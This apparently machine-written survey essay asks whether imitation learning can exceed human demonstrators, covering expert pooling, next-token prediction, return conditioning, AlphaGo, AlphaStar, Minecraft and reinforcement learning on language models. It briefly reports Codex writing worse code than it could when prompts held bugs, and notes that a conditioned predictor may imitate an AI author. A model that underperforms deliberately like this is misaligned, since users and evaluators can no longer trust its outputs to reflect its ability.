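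Abreu and colleagues also tested this in their invented world. They divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and gave each expert different levels of knowledge in different clusters. A setting $\alpha$ controlled how closely experts kept to what they knew. At $\alpha = 1$, an expert never wrote about a cluster they knew nothing about. At $\alpha = 0.8$, an expert wrote down every fact they came to in a cluster they knew fully, and a fifth of the facts they came to in a cluster they didn't know at all. Accuracy improved steadily as $\alpha$ rose. With enough experts and a high enough $\alpha$, the model could get nearly everything right even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts.

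All the settings tested, from 0.8 to 1, describe people who are fairly disciplined about what they write. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, had already argued that language models owe much of their success to people's habit of writing about what they know, but noted exceptions: the people who write the most about conspiracy theories are often the least accurate, and a language model will answer questions about astrology like an astrologer. In Cunningham's mathematical model, if two people with different expertise both write about everything, an AI trained to imitate them probably learns the average of their beliefs and does worse than each of them on their own subject.

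Even perfect selection can't beat the best person on each question, which Cunningham calls "super-strong" superhuman performance.

### Facts that nobody had put together

To go further, a model has to combine what different people know. Cunningham's model shows how this could work. Suppose one customer has paid $5 for coffee with milk and syrup, and $4 for coffee with syrup only. Another has paid $5 for coffee with both, and $4.50 for coffee with milk only. Neither knows what plain coffee costs. A model trained on both of their records could work out that milk costs $1 and syrup $0.50, so plain coffee should cost $3.50. The model has to assume that prices add up, which neither record establishes.

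A language model might similarly translate between two languages that no single person speaks, although Cunningham knew of no explicit confirmation of this.

Abreu and colleagues tested a simple version with questions that need two facts. One expert might know that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another that Morrathis Voidstrider is the head of government there. Neither can say who governs the place where Glimmerhold died. The training data contained six million single-fact paragraphs and 80,000 two-fact answers in which one expert knew both facts. Every test question needed facts from different experts. For this harder task, Abreu and colleagues used a more capable model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters.

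The model could recall nearly all the single facts, but it answered only 34% of the combined questions correctly. Guessing the most common answer of the right kind would have scored 20%. Varying the wording of the single facts raised the result to 37%, while varying the wording of the two-fact examples made no difference. The model scored over 60% when it could write out the intermediate name before answering. But Abreu and colleagues point out that each step is then a fact some expert knows, so the problem becomes one of selection.

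They also suggest why a model would learn to combine facts at all. It could memorise each two-fact answer separately, or store the single facts and learn one rule for chaining them. If training favours simpler solutions, the model should learn to chain once the two-fact examples outnumber the single facts by a fixed margin, which depends on how complex the rule is. Their data had 80,000 examples and about 54,500 facts, so chaining should have been simpler unless the rule was very complex. Accuracy rose as they added examples, but 34% is far from reliable chaining. The supply of examples is also limited, because they have to come from experts who know both facts.

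### How far above the demonstrators?

Work from 2026 has mostly tried to identify which sources to trust rather than counting them all equally. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) weights the answers of several language models by each model's reliability, which it estimates without using any correct answers. The weighted group scored 76.9%, compared with 75.0% for the best single model and about 63% for a plain majority vote. When some voters are much better than others, equal votes can discard most of the information in the best voters' answers.

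Better use of weak sources can also give large gains. In *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), the demonstrators' expertise was only 0.05 to 0.15, on a scale where the best demonstrators in a more varied test reached 0.9. The resulting system performed about as well as ones trained on optimal demonstrations alone. However, the method adds a phase in which the system acts for itself, so the result isn't due to imitation alone. *Trust Functions* (2026) trained a chain of language models on strategy games. Each model learned from the previous one's answers, filtered by how far they could be trusted. The last model did better than one trained on correct answers with the same budget. The teachers were models, though, and each student was larger than its teacher and had already learned a good deal elsewhere.

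Pooling can take a model far above its individual sources, particularly if those sources are weak and make different mistakes. The largest gains, from 20% to over 80% and from 1% to nearly 100%, come from invented worlds in which the researchers chose how the experts would err and what they would write about. With real people, the clearest gain is about 500 rating points in chess, which brought the network only to about the level of an average Lichess player. None of these experiments produced a model that learned from the best players and then beat them. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not. The two-fact questions are the only case here in which a model gave answers that none of its sources could have given, and those answers needed only two facts, both already in the training data.

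## Does predicting what people write take more ability than people have?

A model that chains facts from several people still uses only what somebody already knew. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that training pushes language models further than that. He thinks predicting the next word of all the text on the internet can require more intelligence than the smartest person who wrote any of it has, because a text can be much harder to predict than to write.

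Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Whoever wrote "8051, 83, 97" only had to multiply 83 by 97, but a model that has read "8051" must factor it to predict the next number. Yudkowsky doesn't expect language models to be able to do this when the primes are large. The example only shows that a predictor may need abilities that the writer didn't need.

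Scientific papers are a more realistic case. Suppose a paper describes a trial of a new blood-pressure drug and then reports whether the drug worked. The researchers found out by giving the drug to patients for three years, so they didn't have to predict the result. A model that predicts it from the description has to know enough about the human body to do so without the trial.

If 60% of the drugs in a set of trials work, a model that uses only this rate has an average loss of 0.67 (using natural logarithms) on the word that gives each trial's result. A better model, which assigns 90% probability to one result in each trial and is right 90% of the time, has an average loss of 0.33. Training favours the better model even if no pharmacologist could predict the results as well.

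In the four-doors example, too, the expert knew something the copy didn't. The prize moved at random, so the copy could only learn the average of the expert's choices. But the result of a drug trial depends on the drug, so a model that understands the drug can partly work out what the authors knew.

### An incentive is not yet an ability

Several commenters on Yudkowsky's essay objected that almost every task leaves room above human level, including chess and calculating the digits of pi. The best possible score on a task is also a poor guide to the score that a particular network will reach. Yudkowsky accepted a narrower reading of the claim, that the prediction objective keeps rewarding improvement past human level. That is enough to refute the view that training on human text can produce at most human ability, but not to predict how far a real model will get.

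The incentive may also be very weak. If the drug paper is 10,000 tokens long (tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model predicts), halving the loss on one token lowers the average by about 0.00003. Better guesses about punctuation and stock phrases lower it far more and are easier to learn. Most papers also give their main result in the abstract, so the model already has it as input when predicting the results section. A large enough model may run out of easy improvements and have to learn the hard ones, but the argument doesn't establish how large.

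Training sometimes fails to teach the hard part of a task. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) describes a puzzle in which several paths lead out from a central point, and the model has to write out the one that reaches a given end. During training, the model sees the correct answer up to the step it is predicting. Every step after the first is then easy to predict, because each point leads to only one other. The model learns to follow a path without learning how to choose the right one, so with five paths it succeeds about a fifth of the time.

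A low loss also requires predicting people's mistakes. If a pupil has got most of a page of sums wrong, a good predictor will predict another wrong answer. It may even be able to work out $7 \times 8$ correctly and still print "54". Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who knows someone well enough to play their errors without being equally error-prone. This is a good reason not to judge a model's ability by its imitations, but it also means that someone who simply asks the model a question may get no benefit from that ability.

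*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports that Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, wrote worse code than it was capable of when the code in its prompt contained subtle bugs, even if the prompt also told it to write correct code. The gap was wider for larger models, which are better at prediction.

### People against models at prediction

Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, compared people with language models on the task the models are trained on. In their online game, 60 people worked through random passages from a collection of web pages, repeatedly guessing the most likely next token and then seeing the right answer. They made 18,530 guesses in total.

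The players were right 29% of the time on average, compared with 56% for GPT-3, a large OpenAI model from 2020. Even a model with 125 million parameters beat every player. Practice made little difference. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and they all scored between 26% and 32%. The gap was much smaller on tokens that were whole words, perhaps because people weren't used to predicting fragments or because leaving out fragments removed many rare names.

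Language models are trained to give the correct next token a high probability, which isn't quite the same as guessing the top token. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so in a second game, 54 people saw passages with two possible continuations, one real and one from a small language model, and said how likely each was to be the real one. Shlegeris and colleagues used 1,640 of these comparisons to estimate the players' loss, and it was again worse than that of fairly small models. The method is rough, partly because it assumes that everyone has the same expectations about the next token and plays the game optimally, which the researchers themselves call questionable.

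These models were better than humans at prediction when people still considered them worse at answering questions and writing code. Some of their advantage probably came from wider knowledge, as *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* suggests. A model trained on text about every minor football club has a good chance of predicting the goalkeeper's surname, even if it is bad at planning.

### Asking for better work than the average

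If a model has the ability to do better but is imitating someone mediocre, one remedy is to ask it to imitate someone better. A faithful copy of the three exam experts averages 60% because its input doesn't specify which expert to imitate. If every paper in the training data carried its author's name, we could ask for the expert who scores 70% and get 70%. In this method, called conditioning, the training data include a label such as a score, a rating or an author, and the user chooses the label when running the model.

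Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) built the best-known system of this kind, *Decision Transformer*. It learns from recorded games in which each action comes with the total reward still to follow. To use it, one enters the total one wants, and the model predicts the actions that would go with it. By Bayes' rule, a perfect predictor would choose action $a$ in situation $s$ with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s, R) = \frac{\beta(a \mid s)\,P(R \mid s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \beta(a' \mid s)\,P(R \mid s,a')}$$

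where $\beta(a \mid s)$ is how often the demonstrators took the action and $P(R \mid s,a)$ is how often the score $R$ followed. So conditioning gives more weight to the actions that tended to precede the requested score. If nobody ever got that score, every term is zero and the formula gives no answer. What the model does then depends on how the network happens to generalise.

Models trained to imitate can sometimes extrapolate past the best example in their data. In the Atari game Seaquest, Chen, Lu and colleagues could request a score above the highest in the data and get it. But the data came from a weak program's play, and their model's usual Seaquest score was only about 2.5% of the way from random play to a professional human player's score, so the extrapolation happened far below human skill.

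*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) showed that asking such models for a high score can also backfire, because they don't distinguish good decisions from good luck. Suppose a player can either take 5 points or take a gamble that yields 10 points 10% of the time and nothing otherwise. Only players who gamble ever get 10, so a model asked for 10 points always gambles and averages 1 point.

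In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) studied when the method finds the best policy. Their guarantee requires nearly deterministic outcomes, data that already contain the desired results, and a user who knows which score to request. They also found that the method struggles to combine the good parts of different attempts. If one player does well only in the first half of a level and another only in the second, nobody in the data has a full score, and requesting one may not produce it.

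Chess ratings, which Maia-3 takes as an input, remove much of the effect of luck because they summarise many games. But a request for a rating of 3500 doesn't match any human player in Maia-3's data.

Chess models can also infer a player's strength without a label. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, found an internal estimate of skill in a network trained only to predict the text of games. Raising that estimate increased the network's win rate by up to 2.6 times. The network was therefore already able to play better than it had been, which fits the idea that a predictor chooses weaker moves when the game so far looks weak. The result doesn't show that the network can play better than the best games in its training data.

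The equivalent with language models is to ask for a proof by a famous mathematician or a prize-winning essay. Hubinger and colleagues point out in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that if the requested work is better than any human could produce, its most plausible author may be an AI. A good predictor would then imitate its best guess at what that AI would write, and the reason for trusting a copy of human behaviour would no longer apply.

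### How fast is prediction improving?

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which argues for using log-perplexity to compare AI developers and to inform shared safety standards. Log-perplexity is the average cross-entropy loss on the next token, the same quantity that behavior cloning minimises (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Pachocki reports OpenAI's measurements for 13 base models, on a fixed set of the company's own code that it had kept out of training.

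According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to geometric mean probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token. These small differences in probability multiply across tokens. If two models divide text into the same tokens, the one at 0.76 gives a typical 100-token stretch of code about three million times the probability that the one at 0.91 does.

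In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that METR's range is four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

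Part of this may be OpenAI catching up. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. Anthropic's figures give this some support. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear. Techkoll reports METR's view that the change may be less clear partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

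Small models had already passed people at predicting text by 2022, and prediction has kept improving since. It is less clear what this means for other tasks. Du and colleagues (2024) found that a model's pretraining loss predicted its performance on 12 sets of test questions, regardless of the size of the model or its training data. But on some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain threshold, so it can be hard to tell from a steadily falling loss when a particular ability will appear.

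Models can also improve a great deal while their pretraining loss stays the same. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. This training comes after pretraining, so it doesn't affect pretraining loss, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

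Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much models have recently improved without getting better at predicting text. The study covered 19 public-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose by 6.9 points a year among models with equal log-perplexity. That is about half the overall rate for the best public-weight models, which improved by 13.3 points a year. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading closed models.

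According to Techkoll, METR found no break in the capability indexes to match the sharp fall in OpenAI's loss. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long written reasoning, which can raise or limit their benchmark scores independently of the loss.

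## What did games show when imitation gave way to trial and error?

The effects of imitation and reinforcement learning are easier to separate in games than in language models, because several teams measured a game-playing system's strength with and without reinforcement learning.

Even in games, switching from imitation to trial and error usually changes several things at once. The system gets a reward for winning, plays far more games than people have ever recorded, and often plays them against copies of itself. It may also search through possible future positions before each move. A pure imitator can use search too, so the gains from search shouldn't be attributed to trial and error.

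### AlphaGo

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which in October 2015 became the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap, began by imitating human players. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a network on 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games by players ranked 6 to 9 dan on KGS, an online Go server. The network learned to predict 57% of their moves.

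Without any search, the network had a rating of 1517, on a scale where a 230-point lead means winning about 79% of games. Zen and Crazy Stone, two older programs that had reached 6 dan on KGS, were rated 1888 and 1929. So the network was probably weaker than the weakest people it had copied. That fits what we know about small mistakes in unfamiliar positions. The people also had time to think, whereas the network chose its moves in milliseconds.

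Silver and colleagues then copied this network and had the copy play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Every move counted as +1 if the player won the game and −1 if the player lost. After a day and about 1.3 million games, the new network beat the original in more than 80% of games. Both had the same structure and neither used search, so the improvement must have come from the extra training. But that training included both a reward and eight times as many games as the human record, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

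Search added more. AlphaGo's search looks ahead along moves that the imitating network rates as likely, plays quick simulated games to the end, and tracks which moves lead to wins. Adding this search to networks trained only on human moves raised the rating from 1517 to 2416. Adding a value network, which had learned from self-play to estimate who will win from a given position, raised it to 2890. So about 900 of the 1,370 points came without any network having learned from rewards. The search itself did use the rules to check who had won each simulated game, so it had information about winning that the imitating network lacked.

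The value network also shows why the number of games matters. When Silver and colleagues trained it on the human games, it memorised their results, and its error was 0.19 on positions it had seen but 0.37 on new ones. They then trained it on 30 million self-play positions, each from a different game, and the two errors were almost equal, at about 0.23.

The final program still chose candidate moves with the network trained to imitate human players, because it worked better inside the search than the stronger network trained with rewards. Silver and colleagues suppose this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning settles on a single best one.

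### AlphaGo Zero and its human-trained twin

AlphaGo Zero, introduced in 2017, used no human games. It started with random moves and ran a search of 1,600 simulations before each move. Its network learned to predict both the moves the search selected and the eventual winner. As the network improved, the search became stronger, which improved the network further.

For comparison, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, trained a network with the same architecture on the KGS games and gave it a similar search. The human-trained network predicted 54.3% of professional players' moves, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught one. But the self-taught player overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours of training and ended up much stronger. The self-taught network also predicted the winners of professional games more accurately, with an error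 of 0.177 compared with 0.207.

This comparison is a good test of human games against self-play as a source of training data, since the architecture was the same. It doesn't isolate the effect of reward, because the self-taught network learned from 4.9 million games, about 30 times as many as the KGS players had supplied, and copied the choices of a search instead of a person's.

A larger version trained for 40 days reached 3055 without search and 5185 with it. The score without search is about twice the original imitator's 1517, but self-play accounts for only part of the difference. When Silver and colleagues trained the old and new architectures on identical games, the new one made the program about 1,200 points stronger.

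During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard corner sequences that professionals use, and it later favored variations that were previously unknown. Pooling human players' moves could at best have made the known sequences more reliable. Human beginners learn early about "ladders", a capturing pattern, but AlphaGo Zero learned about them only much later in training.

### StarCraft needed the human games

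StarCraft II is a harder game to learn by trial and error. Players build an economy and an army in real time, see only part of the map, and have about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe AlphaStar, which began by imitating 971,000 recorded games by players rated above 3500, the top 22% of players. They then fine-tuned it on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6200.

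On the public ladder, AlphaStar's three imitation-trained agents, one for each of the game's races, earned ratings of 3947, 3607 and 3544. They were better than 84% of ranked players but barely above the minimum rating required of players whose games were used in training. After 44 days of reinforcement learning, their successors reached ratings between 5835 and 6275, above 99.8% of ranked players. This gain of roughly 2,350 points did not come from search, because AlphaStar doesn't search ahead.

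Simple self-play in StarCraft can cycle through the same strategies without progress, because strategy A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A. AlphaStar's agents therefore trained in a league of current and past versions, including some agents trained specifically to find the others' weaknesses.

Human data remained important throughout. In a smaller experiment, with one map and one pairing of races, Vinyals and colleagues varied how much of it the system used:

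| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitator | 1020 |
| The same, plus a penalty for departing from the imitator | 1400 |
| The same, plus human strategies to follow | 1540 |

The game's own "very easy" computer opponent scored 418 on this scale, so reinforcement learning from scratch did worse than a program meant for beginners. Reinforcement learning that started from the imitator did little better than imitation alone, unless something also kept the system close to human play.

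Vinyals and colleagues explain this with the example of a system that has learned to fight well with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose more often, so it earns less reward and is likely to stop building them. It is very unlikely to find by chance the thousands of correct steps needed to make aircraft worthwhile, but human players have already worked them out. More training might have narrowed the gap, since these runs were much shorter than AlphaStar's full training.

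### The same games with a different training signal

*AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023), a later project on the same game, provides the cleanest test of what reward adds. Its systems learned only from a fixed set of 1.4 million human games and played new games only to measure their strength. An imitator and a reinforcement learner therefore trained on the same games, but the reinforcement learner also used the record of who won.

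First, a network learned from recorded games to estimate a player's chance of winning from a given situation. Training then made an action more likely if the player's chance of winning rose after it, and less likely if that chance fell.

| System | Rating |
|---|---|
| Imitation | 1380 |
| Imitation, fine-tuned on wins by top players | 1485 |
| Imitation, then reward from the recorded results | 1548–1563 |
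| Imitation with an estimate of who will win | 1425 |
| The same, with search during play | 1578 |

Training with reward added about 170 to 180 points, enough to win roughly 73% of games against the plain imitator. Search added about 150 points to a comparable system. These gains are real but fairly modest. Better tuning had already made a larger difference, since the plain imitator was 209 points stronger than the most comparable version of the original AlphaStar imitator. A weak imitator may just be badly trained, and comparing it with a carefully trained reinforcement learner would then exaggerate the benefit of reward.

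Imitators trained on all players beat a built-in opponent in 84% of games, but those trained only on players rated above 6000 won 65%, because they had far fewer games to learn from. Training first on all players and then on games won by the best players worked better than either approach. Sampling at a lower temperature also helped, as it did in chess.

Most of the standard methods for learning from a fixed record failed to improve on imitation, and some never won a game. One of the methods that didn't help was requesting a high score, as Decision Transformer does. In another test, Mathieu and colleagues let the estimate of who would win adapt to the new policy during training, and performance rose and then fell. A system can come to overrate actions that people rarely took. If it can play, it will try them, lose and correct itself, but it can't discover the mistake from a fixed record.

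Live play made a much larger difference. On the same rating scale, the original AlphaStar went from 1545 as a fine-tuned imitator to 2968 after league training, which combined reward, self-play and a huge amount of new experience. Each agent trained on about 50,000 steps a second for 44 days, or 190 billion steps counting repeats, whereas the human dataset in *AlphaStar Unplugged* contains 3.5 billion. The final version also used several orders of magnitude more computing power than the systems trained on fixed records, so the 1,400-point gain doesn't show how much better live play would be with the same computing power.

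### Minecraft from video

Minecraft usually has no opponent, so self-play doesn't apply. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) wanted to train a network on online videos of people playing, but videos don't record which keys the player pressed. They paid contractors to play for about 2,000 hours while a program logged their actions, then used these recordings to train one network to infer a player's actions from video. That network labelled about 70,000 hours of online footage, which they used to train a second network to play by behavior cloning.

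The imitator could chop down trees and make a crafting table, but it came nowhere near making diamond tools. Baker and colleagues fine-tuned it on early-game play and then used reinforcement learning, with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. The resulting model made the pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes, while skilled people typically need more than 20 minutes. Reinforcement learning from a random start earned almost no reward, much as in StarCraft, because a random player will occasionally punch a tree but will practically never mine iron, smelt it and find diamonds.

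### Imitators that should stay human

The Maia chess models are useful as practice partners and for predicting which mistakes a person is likely to make, and a stronger player may be worse for both purposes. The original project trained nine networks, each on games by players in a different narrow rating band, with the bands ranging from about 1100 to 1900. Each network was best at predicting the moves of players of about the strength it had trained on.

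Rewarding Maia for winning would probably make it worse at predicting human chess moves. AlphaGo Zero played Go much better than a similar network trained on human games, but it predicted fewer human moves, and there is little reason to expect chess to be different.

Even without such a reward, the Maia network trained on players rated 1100 to 1200 plays at about 1500. To be a realistic practice partner for those players, the network would have to sample from its move probabilities instead of always choosing the most likely move.

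### Working out what the demonstrators wanted

Inverse reinforcement learning is a third method, between copying people and rewarding a known result. The system infers a reward that would explain what the demonstrators did, then uses reinforcement learning to pursue it. In their survey, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe this as finding out why an expert behaves in a certain way, rather than how the expert behaves.

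Suppose someone walks to the station every morning by a roundabout route. A behavior cloner learns that route. A system that infers that the person wants to reach the station can find a shorter one. But if the person goes that way to pass a bakery, the shorter route is a mistake. The demonstrations fit both explanations, and improving on the demonstrator depends on choosing the right one.

T-REX, which Brown, Goo and colleagues introduced in 2019, was an influential attempt to solve this by ranking the demonstrations from worst to best. The system learns a reward $r(s)$ for each situation $s$ so that better attempts have higher totals. If $\tau_j$ ranks above $\tau_i$, training increases the probability

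$$P(\tau_i \prec \tau_j) = \frac{\exp \sum_{s \in \tau_j} r(s)}{\exp \sum_{s \in \tau_i} r(s) + \exp \sum_{s \in \tau_j} r(s)}$$

For example, if the two attempts have totals of 2 and 3, the model gives the second a 73% chance of being better. If the better attempts get further through a level, the learned reward tends to increase with progress. A reinforcement learner can then go further than anyone in the data.

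T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games, often by more than a factor of two. However, the demonstrators were deliberately undertrained programs, which left plenty of room for improvement. A pattern that separates bad play from mediocre play may also stop being a good guide at higher levels. Someone also has to rank the demonstrations, a limitation that Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) point out in *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*.

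Their own method gives the system the true reward and uses demonstrations to speed up learning. The demonstrations show only the situations the expert passed through, not the expert's actions, so the system explores to find out which of its own actions produce similar changes. It keeps comparing the expert's guidance with what it has learned for itself, and relies less on the expert when it estimates that it can do better alone. In their tests it scored up to 130% higher than a standard reinforcement learner without demonstrations, and it could outperform a mediocre expert, which earlier methods of this kind could not. The expert's skill no longer limits the system's performance, but only because the system can measure success directly.

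*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) uses the fact that some demonstrators are better than others, even if nobody knows which. It assumes neither a true reward nor ranked demonstrations. Suppose Alice acts well 15% of the time and Bob 5% of the time, and each supplies the same amount of data. An action that occurs only in good play will come from Alice three times as often as from Bob, while one that occurs only in bad play will come from Bob slightly more often. So a network that learns to guess who took each action also learns something about which actions are good.

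The method alternates between estimating how good each action is and how skilled each demonstrator is. The estimates would fit the data equally well if "good" and "bad" were swapped, so an expert has to label at least one example. The system then uses the estimated quality of an action as its reward, and updates the estimates as it practises.

This can turn very poor demonstrations into good play, but it relies on the strong assumption that all demonstrators draw on the same good behaviour and the same bad behaviour, only in different proportions. If better players share a mistake that beginners never make, such as overusing an opening trick, the method could treat the mistake as a sign of skill. The second stage can also fail even when the quality estimates are exactly right, because a system that maximises them may keep returning to a few highly rated situations instead of reproducing good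 play as a whole. The paper proves that the method recovers the best behaviour only under extra conditions that rule this out.

### Why games suit trial and error

Go is almost ideal for reinforcement learning. The rules determine exactly who won, a lost game uses up only computing time, and the next can start immediately. The simulator is also perfect, because a game played inside a computer is a real game of Go. AlphaGo Zero used the rules to work out the position after each simulated move and to score finished games. If the rules in its simulator had been slightly wrong, it would have spent millions of practice games learning to win a slightly different game.

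StarCraft games still have exact results and are easy to restart, but the hidden parts of the map make it hard to search ahead, and good strategies are hard to find by chance. In Minecraft, the researchers also had to choose a goal and decide how much each step towards it was worth. They could count pickaxes, but a reward for building an attractive house would have been much harder to write, even though the videos contain plenty of houses for an imitator to copy.

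Outside games, it may be hard to get enough practice. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that reinforcement learning can need millions of interactions before it performs acceptably, which is often impractical when each one is slow or expensive. With enough computers, a program can play a million games of Go in an afternoon, but a drug trial can take three years, and its patients can't be returned to their original condition for another attempt.

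## What has reinforcement learning added to language models trained on human text?

AI systems now solve problems that no person had solved. OpenAI (2026) announced in May 2026 that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find how many pairs of points, among $n$ points in a plane, can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős believed that this number could grow only slightly faster than $n$, and the model found a counterexample. Quanta Magazine calls this the first historically significant proof from an AI model, and notes that it drew on ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. OpenAI hadn't trained the model specifically for mathematics, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

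Six months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis while working with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checking programs.

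Models like these first learn to predict human text and then go through reinforcement learning. We can't tell from a finished proof how much each stage contributed. To find out, we need experiments that compare a model before and after reinforcement learning, or that train the same model in both ways. Most of these experiments use much smaller models.

### One model, before and after

The best-known comparison of this kind is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its researchers created DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to a base model without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question in mathematics, programming or logic. An attempt could earn one reward for a correct final answer and another for using the required format, but its reasoning was not graded.

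The training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares attempts at the same question. If the $G$ attempts earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose all 16 attempts use the right format. If 4 are correct, each correct attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

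DeepSeek tested the model on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. Its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% after about 5.3 million training attempts. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%, far above the average human competitor's score.

The same paper argues that training a model to replicate human reasoning caps its performance at the level of the examples. The rise from 15.6% can't show whether this is true, because the model was compared with its earlier self, not with a model given more training on human examples. The rise also includes the benefit of the model working for longer. R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands as it began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had shown it examples of this after pretraining.

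R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. DeepSeek therefore brought imitation back when training the finished model, R1. It began with thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then alternated between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning.

### The same model trained in two ways

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. They briefly fine-tuned the 11-billion-parameter model Llama-3.2-Vision, then used equal computing power to train it further with one method or the other. One task was to combine the values of four cards to make 24, and the other was to follow directions through city streets.

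They then changed the rules. In training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, and in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. The navigation task used compass directions in training, and "left" and "right" in the test. The model's instructions always stated the current rule. These were the success rates under the new rules, measured per step for navigation:

| Task | Before | After more fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
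|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is the most striking result here. If every demonstration uses "northeast" and none uses "left", a model trained to imitate them can score perfectly in training while ignoring the instruction about which words to use. But this is a weakness of narrow demonstrations. It might well have disappeared if the demonstrations had covered several rules, and pretraining on internet text covers a great many.

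Reinforcement learning was also helped by a checking program, which commented on each answer so the model could try again. When Chu and colleagues allowed only one check, the gain on the new card rules was about half a point, compared with six points for ten checks. Without initial fine-tuning, every attempt at reinforcement learning on the card game failed, because the base model produced long, rambling answers that the checker couldn't grade. But if too much fine-tuning had made a model settle on the training rule, reinforcement learning couldn't get it to follow another.

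### Copying a stronger model

A language model can also imitate a better language model, and then the teacher's level matters more than any human's. DeepSeek fine-tuned several small models on reasoning written by its larger ones. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that these models did better than small models trained directly with the same reinforcement learning. We would expect this if the larger models' solutions include many that a small model would rarely find by trial and error.

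Copying a stronger model can also do harm. In *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models*, Yu, Bi and colleagues (2026) used seven office tasks, such as auditing a payroll and managing a website, with Qwen3-Coder (30 billion parameters) as the weaker model and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the expert. They varied the harness, which is everything that surrounds the model in an agent, including its instructions, tools and the program that manages its context.

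With a basic harness, Qwen's success rate was 29.2%. An automated search then adapted the harness to Qwen's failures, which raised the rate to 78.0%. Gemini scored 93.6% with the same harness. After the researchers fine-tuned Qwen on complete successful runs, mostly Gemini's and some of its own, its success rate fell to 63.1%, and it got worse on all seven tasks.

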